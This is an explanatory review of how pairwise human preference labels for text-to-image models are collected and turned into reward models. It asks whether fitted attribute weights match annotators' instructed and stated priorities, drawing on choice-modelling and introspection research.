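# Do pairwise human preference labels for image models track the attributes people say they weigh?

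## How image preferences are collected and turned into a reward

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Companies and academic groups tune and rank these models using pairwise labels, each of which records which of two images a person picked. The two images are usually made from the same prompt. Public datasets hold from a hundred thousand to more than a million of these labels. A reward model is a second neural network that learns from the labels to predict which image people would pick. It gives an image and its prompt a single score, which is then used in place of human choices.

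Someone choosing between two images may care about several attributes, meaning describable properties on which one image can be better than another. The most common are prompt faithfulness (how fully an image shows what its prompt asked for), fidelity (freedom from visible defects such as artefacts, distortion or impossible anatomy) and aesthetics. A pairwise label records only which image was chosen. Dataset builders tell annotators to weigh particular attributes, and annotators, if asked, will usually name the attributes that influenced them. Whether their choices match the instructions or their stated reasons is an open question, which matters in practice because a reward model has little else to learn from.

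### From a prompt to a stored label

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the preferences in *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application. A user types a prompt, such as "a panda bear as a mad scientist", and the application shows two images. The user clicks the better one, or marks a tie if neither stands out. The application then replaces the losing image with a new one, and the user continues comparing pairs until they change the prompt.

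The dataset entry for one click holds the prompt, the two images and a pair of numbers: [1, 0] if the first image won, [0, 1] if the second did, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. It does not record why the person chose that image. Since the winner stays on the screen, one striking image can beat several new images in a row, so successive labels are not fully independent.

Pick-a-Pic users compare two images and either pick one or call a tie. Without the tie option, this would be what psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). Kirstain and colleagues also piloted versions without ties, one with two images and one with four, and chose this design because users stayed more engaged and agreed with each other more. Their experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. A later release has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO*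 (2026). The entries also include anonymised user identifiers, so a researcher can group the choices by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most pairs. Separating users matters here because an average over thousands of people may not match any one person's priorities.

Pick-a-Pic is also unusual in that the person choosing between images wrote the prompt, so they know what they had in mind, including anything they didn't write down. When Kirstain and colleagues asked outsiders (friends and colleagues, whom the paper calls experts) to predict the users' choices, the outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. In most other datasets, annotators judge images made from a stranger's prompt, sometimes reading it in a machine translation into Chinese, so they can assess faithfulness only to the words as they understood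 them.

Many pairwise labels also come from rankings of several images. For ImageRewardDB, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, did the same with groups of four for the training part of their Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2). Each ranking of four images yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings become 645,090 labels. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but separate choices between pairs can. Pick-a-Pic's separate choices would therefore show traces of a person's priorities shifting from one pair to the next, which a ranking would remove.

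### From labels to a score

Nearly all the reward models in use rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing one image over another depends only on the difference between two scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two images made from the same prompt:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As r(A) pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards one. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all the labels, the loss

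L = −log P(chosen image over rejected image)

Suppose the network currently gives image A a score of 2.0 and image B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the person picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If the person picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. In the scheme Kirstain and colleagues use, a tie pulls the two scores together.

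Some papers write this loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the label and the predicted probabilities. When a pair has a clear winner, the two forms are equal. The supplement to *HPSv3* shows this by reducing both to log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). One intermediate line there reverses the sign inside the sigmoid function, but the final expression is correct.

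If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(73/27), again about 1. The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer A and does not directly measure how much better any of them thinks it is. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that splits opinion. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. Pairs that share a prompt therefore cannot determine how a score for one prompt compares with a score for another. The score also does not record why an image won. An image that wins on beauty and one that wins on prompt faithfulness get the same r if they win the same share of votes against the same rival.

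The amount of noise in the votes depends heavily on which images annotators compare, so a high agreement rate may only mean that the pairs were easy to judge. In HPD v2, Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time on pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, and 62.1% of the time on pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2, which are closer in quality.

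Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, deal with disagreement in two ways. They collect 9 to 19 judgements per pair and train only on pairs above a confidence threshold of 95%. They also replace each image's single score with a bell curve, for which the network outputs a mean and a spread, and average the Bradley–Terry probability over the two curves so that an image with an uncertain score counts for less. The filtering probably tends to remove pairs in which a beautiful image doesn't follow the prompt and a plain one does, because people often disagree about them. Those pairs would also be the most informative about how people trade one attribute against another.

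Five reward models recur in the literature. Most of them build on CLIP or BLIP, older networks trained to match images with captions.

| Reward model | Starting network | Labels it learned from | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 examples from Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application, on their own prompts |
| ImageReward | BLIP | ImageRewardDB: 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts, less a small test set | Trained annotators from a commercial labelling firm |
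| HPSv2 | CLIP | 645,090 training pairs from HPD v2 | A team of 57 contractors |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | About 1.5 million pairs from several datasets | Annotators screened against professional artists, plus users of two image services |
| MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) | CLIP | The MHP dataset: 918,000 choices | Annotators, who also voted on separate attributes |

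The supplement to *HPSv3* describes a training mixture of 652,000 newly collected pairwise comparisons, 250,000 filtered from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 150,000 choices that users of the image service Midjourney made during ordinary use. The people who made all these comparisons had different instructions or none, but the loss treats their choices as evidence about one underlying score.

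### What the score is for

The oldest use of reward models is ranking image generators. A researcher runs several generators on the same prompts, averages the reward model's scores for each, and publishes the ranking. Kirstain and colleagues tested this method against 14,000 real user choices covering 45 generator configurations. They converted both the users' choices and the reward models' predictions into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. PickScore's ratings correlated with the users' at 0.79 and ImageReward's at 0.49. Part of that gap may be because PickScore was trained on choices made in the same application.

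Reward models are also used to select images. The generator makes many images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the top one. In a test by Kirstain and colleagues with 100 candidates per prompt, human judges preferred the image with the highest PickScore to a random image from the unmodified prompt in 71.4% of cases, and to the image rated highest by an aesthetics-only predictor in 85.1%.

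The score can also be used to train the generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward of the generated images minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned generator and the original. A smaller β lets training move the generator further from the original to raise the score. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method for diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. They stop at a random point between the 30th and 40th of 40 steps, predict the finished image from there, score it with ImageReward and use the gradient of the score to update the generator's weights. They chose that range because they observed that scores at earlier steps could not yet separate good images from bad ones.

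Errors in the score matter more in some of these uses than in others. An average over thousands of images can still be reliable when many individual scores are wrong. Selecting the top image out of 100 favours images that the reward model overrates, and training can lead the generator to produce kinds of images that no annotator compared.

### What annotators are told to weigh

The instructions differ more than the shared phrase "human preference" suggests, and papers that summarise them do not always get them right.

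Pick-a-Pic gives its users almost no instructions, and none on how to balance beauty against faithfulness to the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues write that users select their "preferred option". *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the on-screen instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." This wording is second-hand, but it fits Kirstain and colleagues' description.

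Public arenas work in a similar way. According to Mannering and colleagues, a visitor to LMArena enters a prompt, receives images from two models and picks the one they prefer. LMArena uses these votes to compute an Elo ranking. Mannering and colleagues don't mention any criteria for the choice.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues gave their labelers a guidance document that asks them to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and names two aspects, text-image alignment and image quality. If one image is ahead in aesthetic appeal and fidelity, or the other is severely distorted or blurred, the better-looking image ranks first even when the other matches the prompt more closely. Labelers should use the prompt to decide only when the images are about equal in aesthetics and personal preference. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", an image that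 shows elf ears instead of horns ranks above one in which the cat has serious structural faults. Prompt faithfulness in HPD v2 is therefore close to a tie-breaker, and a reward model trained on these labels that favours attractive images that depart from the prompt may be reproducing the instructions accurately.

ImageRewardDB's instructions look stricter but still leave room for personal preference. Xu and colleagues told annotators to judge alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, where harmlessness means the absence of violent, pornographic, demeaning or disturbing content. For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness count for more than alignment. The exception is an image that clearly matches the text better, is only slightly worse on the other two criteria and stays out of sensitive areas. In borderline cases, annotators should ask themselves, "Which generated images would you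 prefer to receive from AI painters?"

The definition of fidelity also brings in aesthetics. The document first describes fidelity as being true to an object's shape and characteristics, so Spider-Man should have two legs. But the top mark on its seven-point fidelity scale goes to images that are both error-free and "beautiful and coordinated". Mannering and colleagues describe ImageRewardDB as the dataset whose instructions focus least on personal preference or aesthetics. The comparison is fair, but an annotator who followed the scale exactly would still have given credit for beauty as part of fidelity.

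HPDv3, the dataset made for HPSv3, has the largest gap between the annotation instructions and their summary. Ma and colleagues say that annotators chose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and the body of the supplement puts prompt alignment first in a similar list. Under the guideline reprinted in the supplement, however, annotators were to combine "detail finesse, chipping, text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions" and choose the image they preferred. "Text" there could mean the prompt or lettering inside the picture. The only unambiguous mention of prompt alignment is in a tip underneath, which warns annotators not to consider only the correlation between text and image, and to disregard image size. The supplement's two sample records also report how many users identified an image "as synthetic", which is not a question about preference, though the wording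 may be left over from another task.

None of these documents gives an attribute a numerical weight. HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB rank the attributes by priority, with exceptions, HPDv3 lists them in no order, and Pick-a-Pic leaves the weighting to the user. A dataset can test whether annotators followed their instructions only on pairs where the attributes conflict, because if one image is better on every attribute, all of the instructions lead to the same choice.

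The builders also steer the labels by choosing whom to hire. Xu and colleagues rejected candidates whose test answers agreed poorly with those of the researchers and the other annotators. Ma and colleagues required candidates to match the labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from a set labelled by 20 professional artists. Wu and colleagues tested candidates on 300 groups of images but hired some who did badly if they could adequately explain their choices. Screening tests influence the labels much as written instructions do, because the people who pass already share the priorities of whoever made the answer key. Wu and colleagues also assumed that a good explanation after the fact indicates a sound choice.

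### Instructed, stated and captured weights

"What people say they weigh" covers at least three kinds of evidence. An instructed weight is how much importance the guidelines give an attribute. A stated weight is how much a person says the attribute matters to their choice, whether they say so before or after choosing. The third kind is answers to separate questions about each attribute, such as which of two images follows the prompt better. These answers only record how the person thinks the images differ, though they are often treated as weights. All three can be compared with the captured weight, which is how much an attribute matters according to a statistical model fitted to the person's choices.

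An invented example shows how an annotator's label can differ from her stated priorities. The prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". Image A shows that, but in flat light and dull colours. Image B is lovely, but the door is green. The annotator follows the HPD v2 rules and picks B. When asked what matters most to her in a generated image, she says it should show what she typed. When asked which of these two follows the prompt better, she says A. These answers don't contradict each other, because she followed the instruction, reported her own priorities (correctly or not) and noticed the green door. A captured weight would express how much extra beauty makes up for a wrong door, but that can't be worked out from her answers or from a single click.

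Evidence about one of these therefore does not settle the others. If the choices in HPD v2 turn out to depend mostly on aesthetics, the labelers could have been following their instructions, or they could have chosen this way without them. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that varies the instructions, which can shift how people rank images. A sincere statement of priorities also does not show that those priorities affected the person's choices. People may not know what influenced them, or may give the reason that sounds most respectable, and someone who says how much an attribute matters before choosing may then choose to match that statement.

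Attribute ratings that agree with the overall choice may not explain it, because the overall preference can also influence the ratings. Under the halo effect, an overall impression or one striking attribute influences how people judge the other attributes, so a person who already likes image B may rate its anatomy more favourably. Annotators for ImageRewardDB first rated every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, alignment and fidelity, then ranked the images. Xu and colleagues told them that the system would not accept a ranking inconsistent with their earlier scores. Some of the agreement between ratings and rankings in that dataset therefore comes from this requirement.

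The reward model is trained on very little of this. Its loss uses only a prompt, two images and a label for which image the annotator preferred. Xu and colleagues collected ratings, problem checkboxes and rankings, but the ImageReward loss uses only the rankings, and the guidelines are not an input to the network either. If a reward model weights attributes as the guidelines prescribe, it is because the annotators' choices reflected that weighting and the model learned it from them.

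A reward model trained on these labels may not recover how people weigh different attributes. Su and colleagues note that two images made from one prompt often differ in style, artefacts and correctness together, so a network can predict the winner from looks without working out whether the image matches the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had already noticed a similar pattern in 2023. When PickScore and the CLIP network it started from ranked images differently, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more aesthetically pleasing image, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt. PickScore may have learned the users' own weighting, or a shortcut that happened to fit their clicks.

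## What a set of choices can reveal about attribute weights

A researcher would need to know how users weigh attributes to find out whether PickScore learned that weighting or a shortcut. The standard way to estimate the weighting is to treat each image's score as a weighted sum of its attributes and find the weights that best predict users' choices. The method is sound, but it needs data that most preference datasets don't contain.

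### Fitting the weights

Suppose someone has measured several attributes of every image. One unit of faithfulness might be one element of the prompt shown correctly, and one unit of aesthetics a step on a rating scale. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the amounts by which image A beats image B on each attribute. If the score is a weighted sum, the gap between the two scores is

r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

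and the Bradley–Terry model turns this gap into a probability that a person picks A. A model of this form is a logistic regression, and the fitted w's are the captured weights. Their unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. With a weight of 1, a one-unit advantage multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an image that is otherwise equal to its rival wins 73.1% of the time. With a weight of 2 it wins 88.1% of the time.

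The prediction error for each pair is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, minus the predicted probability of A. With the best-fitting weights, these errors, each multiplied by the pair's difference on an attribute, sum to zero over the dataset for every attribute. In the simplest case, some pairs differ only in aesthetics and others only in faithfulness, and each group determines one weight. Pairs in which the two attributes conflict then provide a check. If the weights are 1 for aesthetics and 2 for faithfulness, an image that is one unit ahead on faithfulness and one unit behind on aesthetics should win 73.1% of the time.

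The size of a fitted weight depends on how consistently people choose as well as on what they value. If two annotators have the same priorities, the one whose choices are noisier will have smaller weights on every attribute, but the ratios between the weights will be the same. Fitting these weights also assumes that people choose by a weighted sum of attributes. A weighted sum can only approximate a tie-breaking rule like the one in the HPD v2 guidelines, so if annotators follow such a rule, the fitted weight on faithfulness will depend on how many pairs in the dataset are nearly tied on beauty.

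### A heavy attribute that rarely differs

An annotator gives faithfulness a weight of 2 and aesthetics a weight of 1, and she accurately reports that faithfulness matters twice as much to her. She compares images from generators that follow prompts about equally well. Aesthetics differs by one unit in every pair, but faithfulness differs by one unit in only 10% of pairs. In half of that 10%, the prettier image is also the more faithful one.

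| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | How often she picks the prettier image |
|---|---|---|
| Equal faithfulness | 90% | 73.1% |
| Prettier image is more faithful | 5% | 95.3% |
| Prettier image is less faithful | 5% | 26.9% |

A scorer that uses only aesthetics always picks the prettier image and agrees with 71.9% of her labels. The ideal scorer, which uses both of her weights, makes a different prediction only for the 5% of pairs in conflict, and agrees with 74.2%. Ignoring the attribute she cares about most therefore lowers agreement by 2.3 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so if the two scorers were tested on separate sets of that size, the worse one could easily score higher.

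Her labels also provide only a weak training signal for using the prompt. The average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.594 for the best scorer that uses only aesthetics and 0.563 for one that uses both attributes, a reduction of about 5%.

An analyst who has measured both attributes can still estimate their weights from the labels. A regression on 1,000 of these pairs gives a standard error of about 0.29 for the faithfulness weight and about 0.07 for the aesthetics weight. The faithfulness estimate is less precise, but precise enough to show that faithfulness has the larger weight. High agreement with held-out labels, the usual measure of a reward model, is therefore poor evidence that the model weighs attributes as people do.

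### A defect that few people look at

Two images are equal except that one contains a malformed hand. An annotator who notices the hand minds it a great deal, by 3 logits, but she inspects that part of the picture in only 30% of trials. When she looks, the sound image wins 95.3% of the time, and when she doesn't, she picks at random. Overall it wins

0.30 × 0.953 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.636

A regression that assumes she always sees the hand would give it a weight of 0.56, the logit of 63.6%. If she truthfully says that mangled hands ruin a picture for her, an analyst comparing her statement with the regression would wrongly conclude that she exaggerates.

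Other combinations of inspection rate and weight fit the same 63.6%. She could inspect the hand every time and give it a weight of 0.56 logits, or inspect it half the time and give it a weight of 1.22. This pair rules out only inspection rates below about 27%, at which even an unlimited dislike of bad hands would produce too few wins. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the same ambiguity in models of attention to whole options, where several preference orderings, each with its own attention rule, can represent one observed distribution of choices.

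Pairs in which the images also differ in beauty can narrow this down. Suppose the sound image is uglier by 3 logits. If the annotator notices the flawed hand in only 30% of trials but minds it by 3 logits when she does, the two considerations cancel in those trials, and the sound image wins 18.3% of the time overall. If she always notices the hand and minds it by 0.56 logits, the sound image wins only 8.0% of the time. This comparison assumes the logistic curve is accurate at its extremes, where datasets usually have few labels.

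### Two kinds of annotator in one pool

Suppose that 60% of annotators choose only by aesthetics and 40% only by faithfulness, and that all of them say so. When the prettier image is less faithful, it wins 60% of the labels. The pooled labels look like those of one person with a mild preference (0.41 logits) for the prettier image, although no annotator has a mild preference.

A weighted sum also fails to fit the pooled choices. If two images differ only in aesthetics, the first group picks the prettier one and the second group splits evenly, so the prettier image wins 80% of the time, which gives aesthetics a weight of 1.39 logits. If they differ only in faithfulness, the more faithful image wins 70% of the time, which gives faithfulness a weight of 0.85 logits. Adding these weights predicts that an image ahead on both attributes wins 90.3% of the time, but in this pool it always wins. *Direct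 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that even if every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, the pool need not follow any single one.

A model fitted to pooled labels still ranks the options. Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimisation, which tunes a generator on the labels without a separate reward model. With unlimited data, this method ranks each option by its chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the dataset, so the ranking depends on the mix of alternatives. They argue that similar conclusions hold for methods that use a reward model. In their example, one group of annotators values three options at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third option's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the first option ahead of the second,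 though nobody's preferences have changed. Adding another generator to an image dataset could likewise change how important an attribute appears.

Shirali and colleagues would rather train on the average of the groups' rewards, which in this example favours the second option throughout. They show that anonymous labels cannot reveal that average. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction.

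A 60–40 split can also arise without any division between groups. Every annotator might pick the prettier image 60% of the time, or one in five might always pick it while the other four have no preference and click at random because they must choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these explanations. Under each one, two different annotators disagree on 48% of labels.

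Showing the same pair to the same annotator twice helps distinguish stable differences between people from individual wavering. If the pool divides into two fixed groups, each person gives the same answer both times, but if everyone wavers, people contradict themselves 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that, with answers coded as +1 or −1, the rate at which different annotators disagree minus the rate at which annotators contradict themselves is exactly half the variance of annotators' average answers. An option to abstain measures the remaining quantity, the share of responses with no preference behind them. Pick-a-Pic's tie button is close to such an option.

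In their simulations, a rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance at telling apart lasting disagreement, noise and lack of preference. Only a rule that used both repeated comparisons and abstentions separated all three reliably. They generated the data from their own model, which assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first once her lasting preferences are known. A real annotator may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make her preferences look firmer than they are.

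### Attributes that vary together

The overlap between attributes that Su and colleagues noted makes their weights hard to separate. If the prettier image in every pair is also the more faithful one, by the same number of units, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 2 then fit as well as weights of 3 and 0, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the correlation is high but imperfect, the weights can be estimated, but not precisely. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two attributes multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about ten, so an analyst would need about ten times as many pairs to get the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

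Leaving an attribute out of the regression can be worse, because the result may be precise and wrong. Take an annotator who chooses only by faithfulness, with a weight of 2, and gives beauty no weight at all. The images differ by one unit on both attributes in every pair, and the prettier one is the more faithful in 80% of pairs. An analyst has measured only aesthetics. The prettier image wins

0.80 × 0.881 + 0.20 × 0.119 = 0.728

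so the regression gives aesthetics a weight of 0.99. In a linear model, the borrowed weight would be the omitted attribute's weight times the slope that relates it to the measured one, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2; the curve of the logistic function reduces this to 0.99. If the analyst adds faithfulness to the regression, the weight on aesthetics falls to zero. If he adds a poor measure of faithfulness, such as an automatic score that misses half of the errors, aesthetics keeps part of the weight it borrowed.

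Researchers can break the correlation between aesthetics and faithfulness by designing the pairs. For one prompt, they could prepare four images: beautiful and faithful, beautiful and unfaithful, plain and faithful, and plain and unfaithful. Of the six possible pairs, two differ only in aesthetics and two differ only in faithfulness. In the fifth, one image is better on both attributes, and in the sixth, each image is better on one. These last two pairs also test whether preferences follow a weighted sum, since beauty might count for less when an image doesn't match the prompt.

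Su and colleagues use a different design, pairing one image with two prompts, only one of which describes it correctly. They split a reward model's score into an image-only part, which is the image's average score over many prompts, and a remainder that depends on the match between image and prompt. Both parts contribute to the score gap between two different images, but the image-only part cancels when the image is the same, so these pairs isolate faithfulness. Because aesthetics never differs within a pair, they cannot show how much beauty would make up for a wrong door. Their labels also come from captions known to be right or wrong, not from anyone's preference.

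### Modelling attention separately from value

Economists have studied a problem close to that of the unseen hand under the name attribute non-attendance, mostly in surveys where people choose between train journeys, doctors or products described by a list of attributes. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, set out the usual model. Each person attends to some subset s of the attributes and ignores the rest. With K attributes there are 2^K possible subsets. Let λ_sk be 1 if subset s includes attribute k and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of one person's series of choices is then

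P(choices) = Σ_s π_s × Π_t P(choice t, with weights λ_s1 w₁, …, λ_sK w_K)

where π_s is the share of people who use subset s. If attention to one attribute is independent of attention to the others, π_s is a product with one factor for each attribute: γ_k if the subset includes attribute k and 1 − γ_k if it doesn't. The model thus has two numbers for each attribute, the probability γ_k that a person attends to it and its value w_k to someone who does.

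Estimated attribute weights can change a great deal when a model separates whether people consider an attribute from how much weight they give it. Hole (2010), in *A discrete choice model with endogenous attribute attendance*, fitted models with and without this separation to 425 patients' choices between general practitioners. The weight on a thorough physical examination was 1.156 in the plain logit and 5.325 in the attendance model, which put the probability that a patient considered it at all at 0.602. The weight on cost grew proportionally more, from −0.040 to −0.330, with an attendance probability of 0.295. The estimated price that patients would pay for a thorough examination therefore fell from £28.98 to £16.14.

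These estimates of how many people ignore an attribute depend heavily on what else the model allows to vary. Someone who gives an attribute a very small weight makes nearly the same choices as someone who ignores it, so a model that allows only two weights, zero and a single shared value, will count many of these people as ignoring it. Hess and colleagues fitted such a model to 368 commuters who made ten choices each, and 44% appeared to ignore the fare. When they let the weight on fare vary continuously from person to person, the share fell to zero. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, it fell from 39% to 16%. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used a more flexible model with 2,048 classes of people and found that waiting time was the only attribute anyone appeared to ignore. About 23% of the sample did so, and even that result depended on assuming that nobody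 likes to wait. However, *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) compared models across ten applications and found that assuming everyone considers every attribute often biased the weights.

The standard model also assumes that a person attends to the same attributes throughout the survey. With images, attention probably varies from pair to pair, which makes repeated choices less informative. If 30% of annotators always inspect the hand and the others never do, two different annotators disagree 46.3% of the time and the same annotator contradicts herself 37.7% of the time. If every annotator inspects the hand in 30% of trials, both rates are 46.3%, the same as if everyone always inspected it but gave it little weight.

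Separating those last two possibilities requires measuring attention, or changing it without changing how much people care. One way is to enlarge the hand, or make annotators look at it, in a random half of trials. If a bad hand counts against an image by 3 logits when annotators notice it, but they usually miss it, the share choosing the image with the good hand rises from 63.6% to 95.3% in those trials. If they always noticed the hand and cared little, the share doesn't change. However, drawing attention to the hand may also persuade annotators that hands matter.

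Eye tracking and people's own statements can also help identify which attributes they used. In *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2018) let the estimated probability that a person attended to each attribute depend on measured gaze. In *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2012) did the same with doctors' statements about which attributes they had ignored, and found the statements a useful indicator. Neither measure replaces the choice data, because people can look at an attribute without using it or misremember which ones they used.

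*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) claims to recover attention from choices alone. In its theoretical model, each attribute has an attention probability and a ranking of the options. The paper proves that both are uniquely determined if an analyst can observe choices with one attribute in play at a time, including menus with a single option that people may decline. Designed image pairs could supply part of that data. But under the model's multiplicative rule, when two options differ on a single attribute, people choose the better one with a probability equal to the attention that attribute receives. For the malformed hand, this gives an attention probability of 0.636, more than twice the true rate of 0.30. The rule cannot represent the true rate because it requires attention above one half. It also cannot distinguish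 a severe defect that few people notice from a slight one that everybody sees, because its rankings don't include how much better one option is than another.

In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021) instead use menus of different sizes and assume that an option's chance of being considered never rises as the menu grows. In a travel experiment, the preferences they recovered closely matched the rankings people reported. This is encouraging evidence for self-reports about whole options, but it doesn't test self-reports about attribute weights. Datasets of image pairs also lack the variation in menu size that the method relies on.

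### What a valid test needs

To test whether choices track the attributes people say they weigh, a study has to vary those attributes independently and include many pairs in which they conflict. Ordinary sampling may not produce enough conflicting pairs. In the example of rare differences, only 50 of the 1,000 pairs contain a conflict, and those 50 are spread across the annotators.

Each person also has to make many choices, because a weight estimated from pooled choices can differ from every individual's weight. An annotator who gives faithfulness a weight of 2 and another attribute a weight of 1 picks the more faithful image in 73.1% of pairs where each image is one unit better on one of the two attributes. A researcher needs about 35 such pairs from her alone to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that she favours faithfulness at all. Showing her some of the pairs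 twice, with enough other pairs in between that she is unlikely to remember her answer, would measure how consistent she is.

Stated weights have to be on a scale that can be converted to that of the captured weights, and ordinary importance ratings are not. For the annotator who rarely sees differences in faithfulness, one unit of faithfulness matters twice as much as one unit of aesthetics. But the typical size of a difference in her batch (its standard deviation) is 1 unit for aesthetics and only 0.32 for faithfulness. Scaled by these differences, faithfulness has a weight of 0.63 and aesthetics has a weight of 1. She should therefore say faithfulness if asked what matters more in a generated image, but aesthetics if asked what influenced her choices that afternoon. Both answers are correct, and a rating of "8 out of 10" could be an answer to either question.

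A trade-off question avoids this. The researcher shows her the plain picture of a red bicycle against a blue door and asks how much more beautiful the version with the green door would have to be before she picked it. Her answer is a ratio of two weights. A regression on her choices can also estimate this ratio, and noise in her clicking does not systematically change it. If her weights are 1 for beauty and 2 for faithfulness, and the green door makes the picture one unit less faithful, she should ask for two more units of beauty.

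## Psychological experiments on whether people can report their own weights

The trade-off question helps only if the annotator can answer it. When she says that the picture with the green door would have to be two units more beautiful, she is describing her own mental process, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how well people can do that. Their experiments use stockings, faces, snacks, rented homes, films and text written by language models, so applying the results to generated images requires some care.

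### The case against self-reports

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. A person may be unaware of an influence, unaware of her response, or aware of both but unaware that one affected the other. An annotator can easily know that an image has rich colours and that she picked it, without knowing that she picked it because of the colours.

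Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using a plausible theory of what usually influences such choices, so their reports are accurate when the theory happens to be right. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), none of them mentioned position, and they instead described differences between the stockings. Similarly, an annotator comparing images might say "It follows the prompt better" whether or not the prompt influenced her, because that is a plausible reason for preferring almost any image.

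*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of the stocking experiment is mistaken about what introspection should be able to reach. A participant may correctly report that the right-hand pair looked better to her and be wrong only about what made it look better. An annotator who says she chose an image for its beauty could likewise be right about her impression and wrong about which colours or shapes produced it.

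In the lens model, which goes back to Hammond in 1955, a judge cannot observe a quality directly and has to infer it from cues (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*). In a picture, the cues might be contrast, sharpness and the number of fingers, and the inferred qualities might be aesthetics and fidelity.

In a method called policy capturing, psychologists show a judge many cases with varying cues, estimate her weights from her judgements by regression, and compare them with the weights she reports. Chen and colleagues cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992) and Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) for the usual finding that the two sets of weights agree only in part. They add that a poor match doesn't have to mean poor insight, because the judge may apply her weights inconsistently or the analyst may have measured cues that differ from the attributes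 she had in mind.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested explanations more directly by asking people to explain choices they had not made. According to NEJM Clinician, the experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. In six trials, the experimenters then showed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of those six they had secretly substituted the rejected face.

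Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations did not differ from explanations of real choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the society that later interviews had confirmed the effect, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say that something was odd. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

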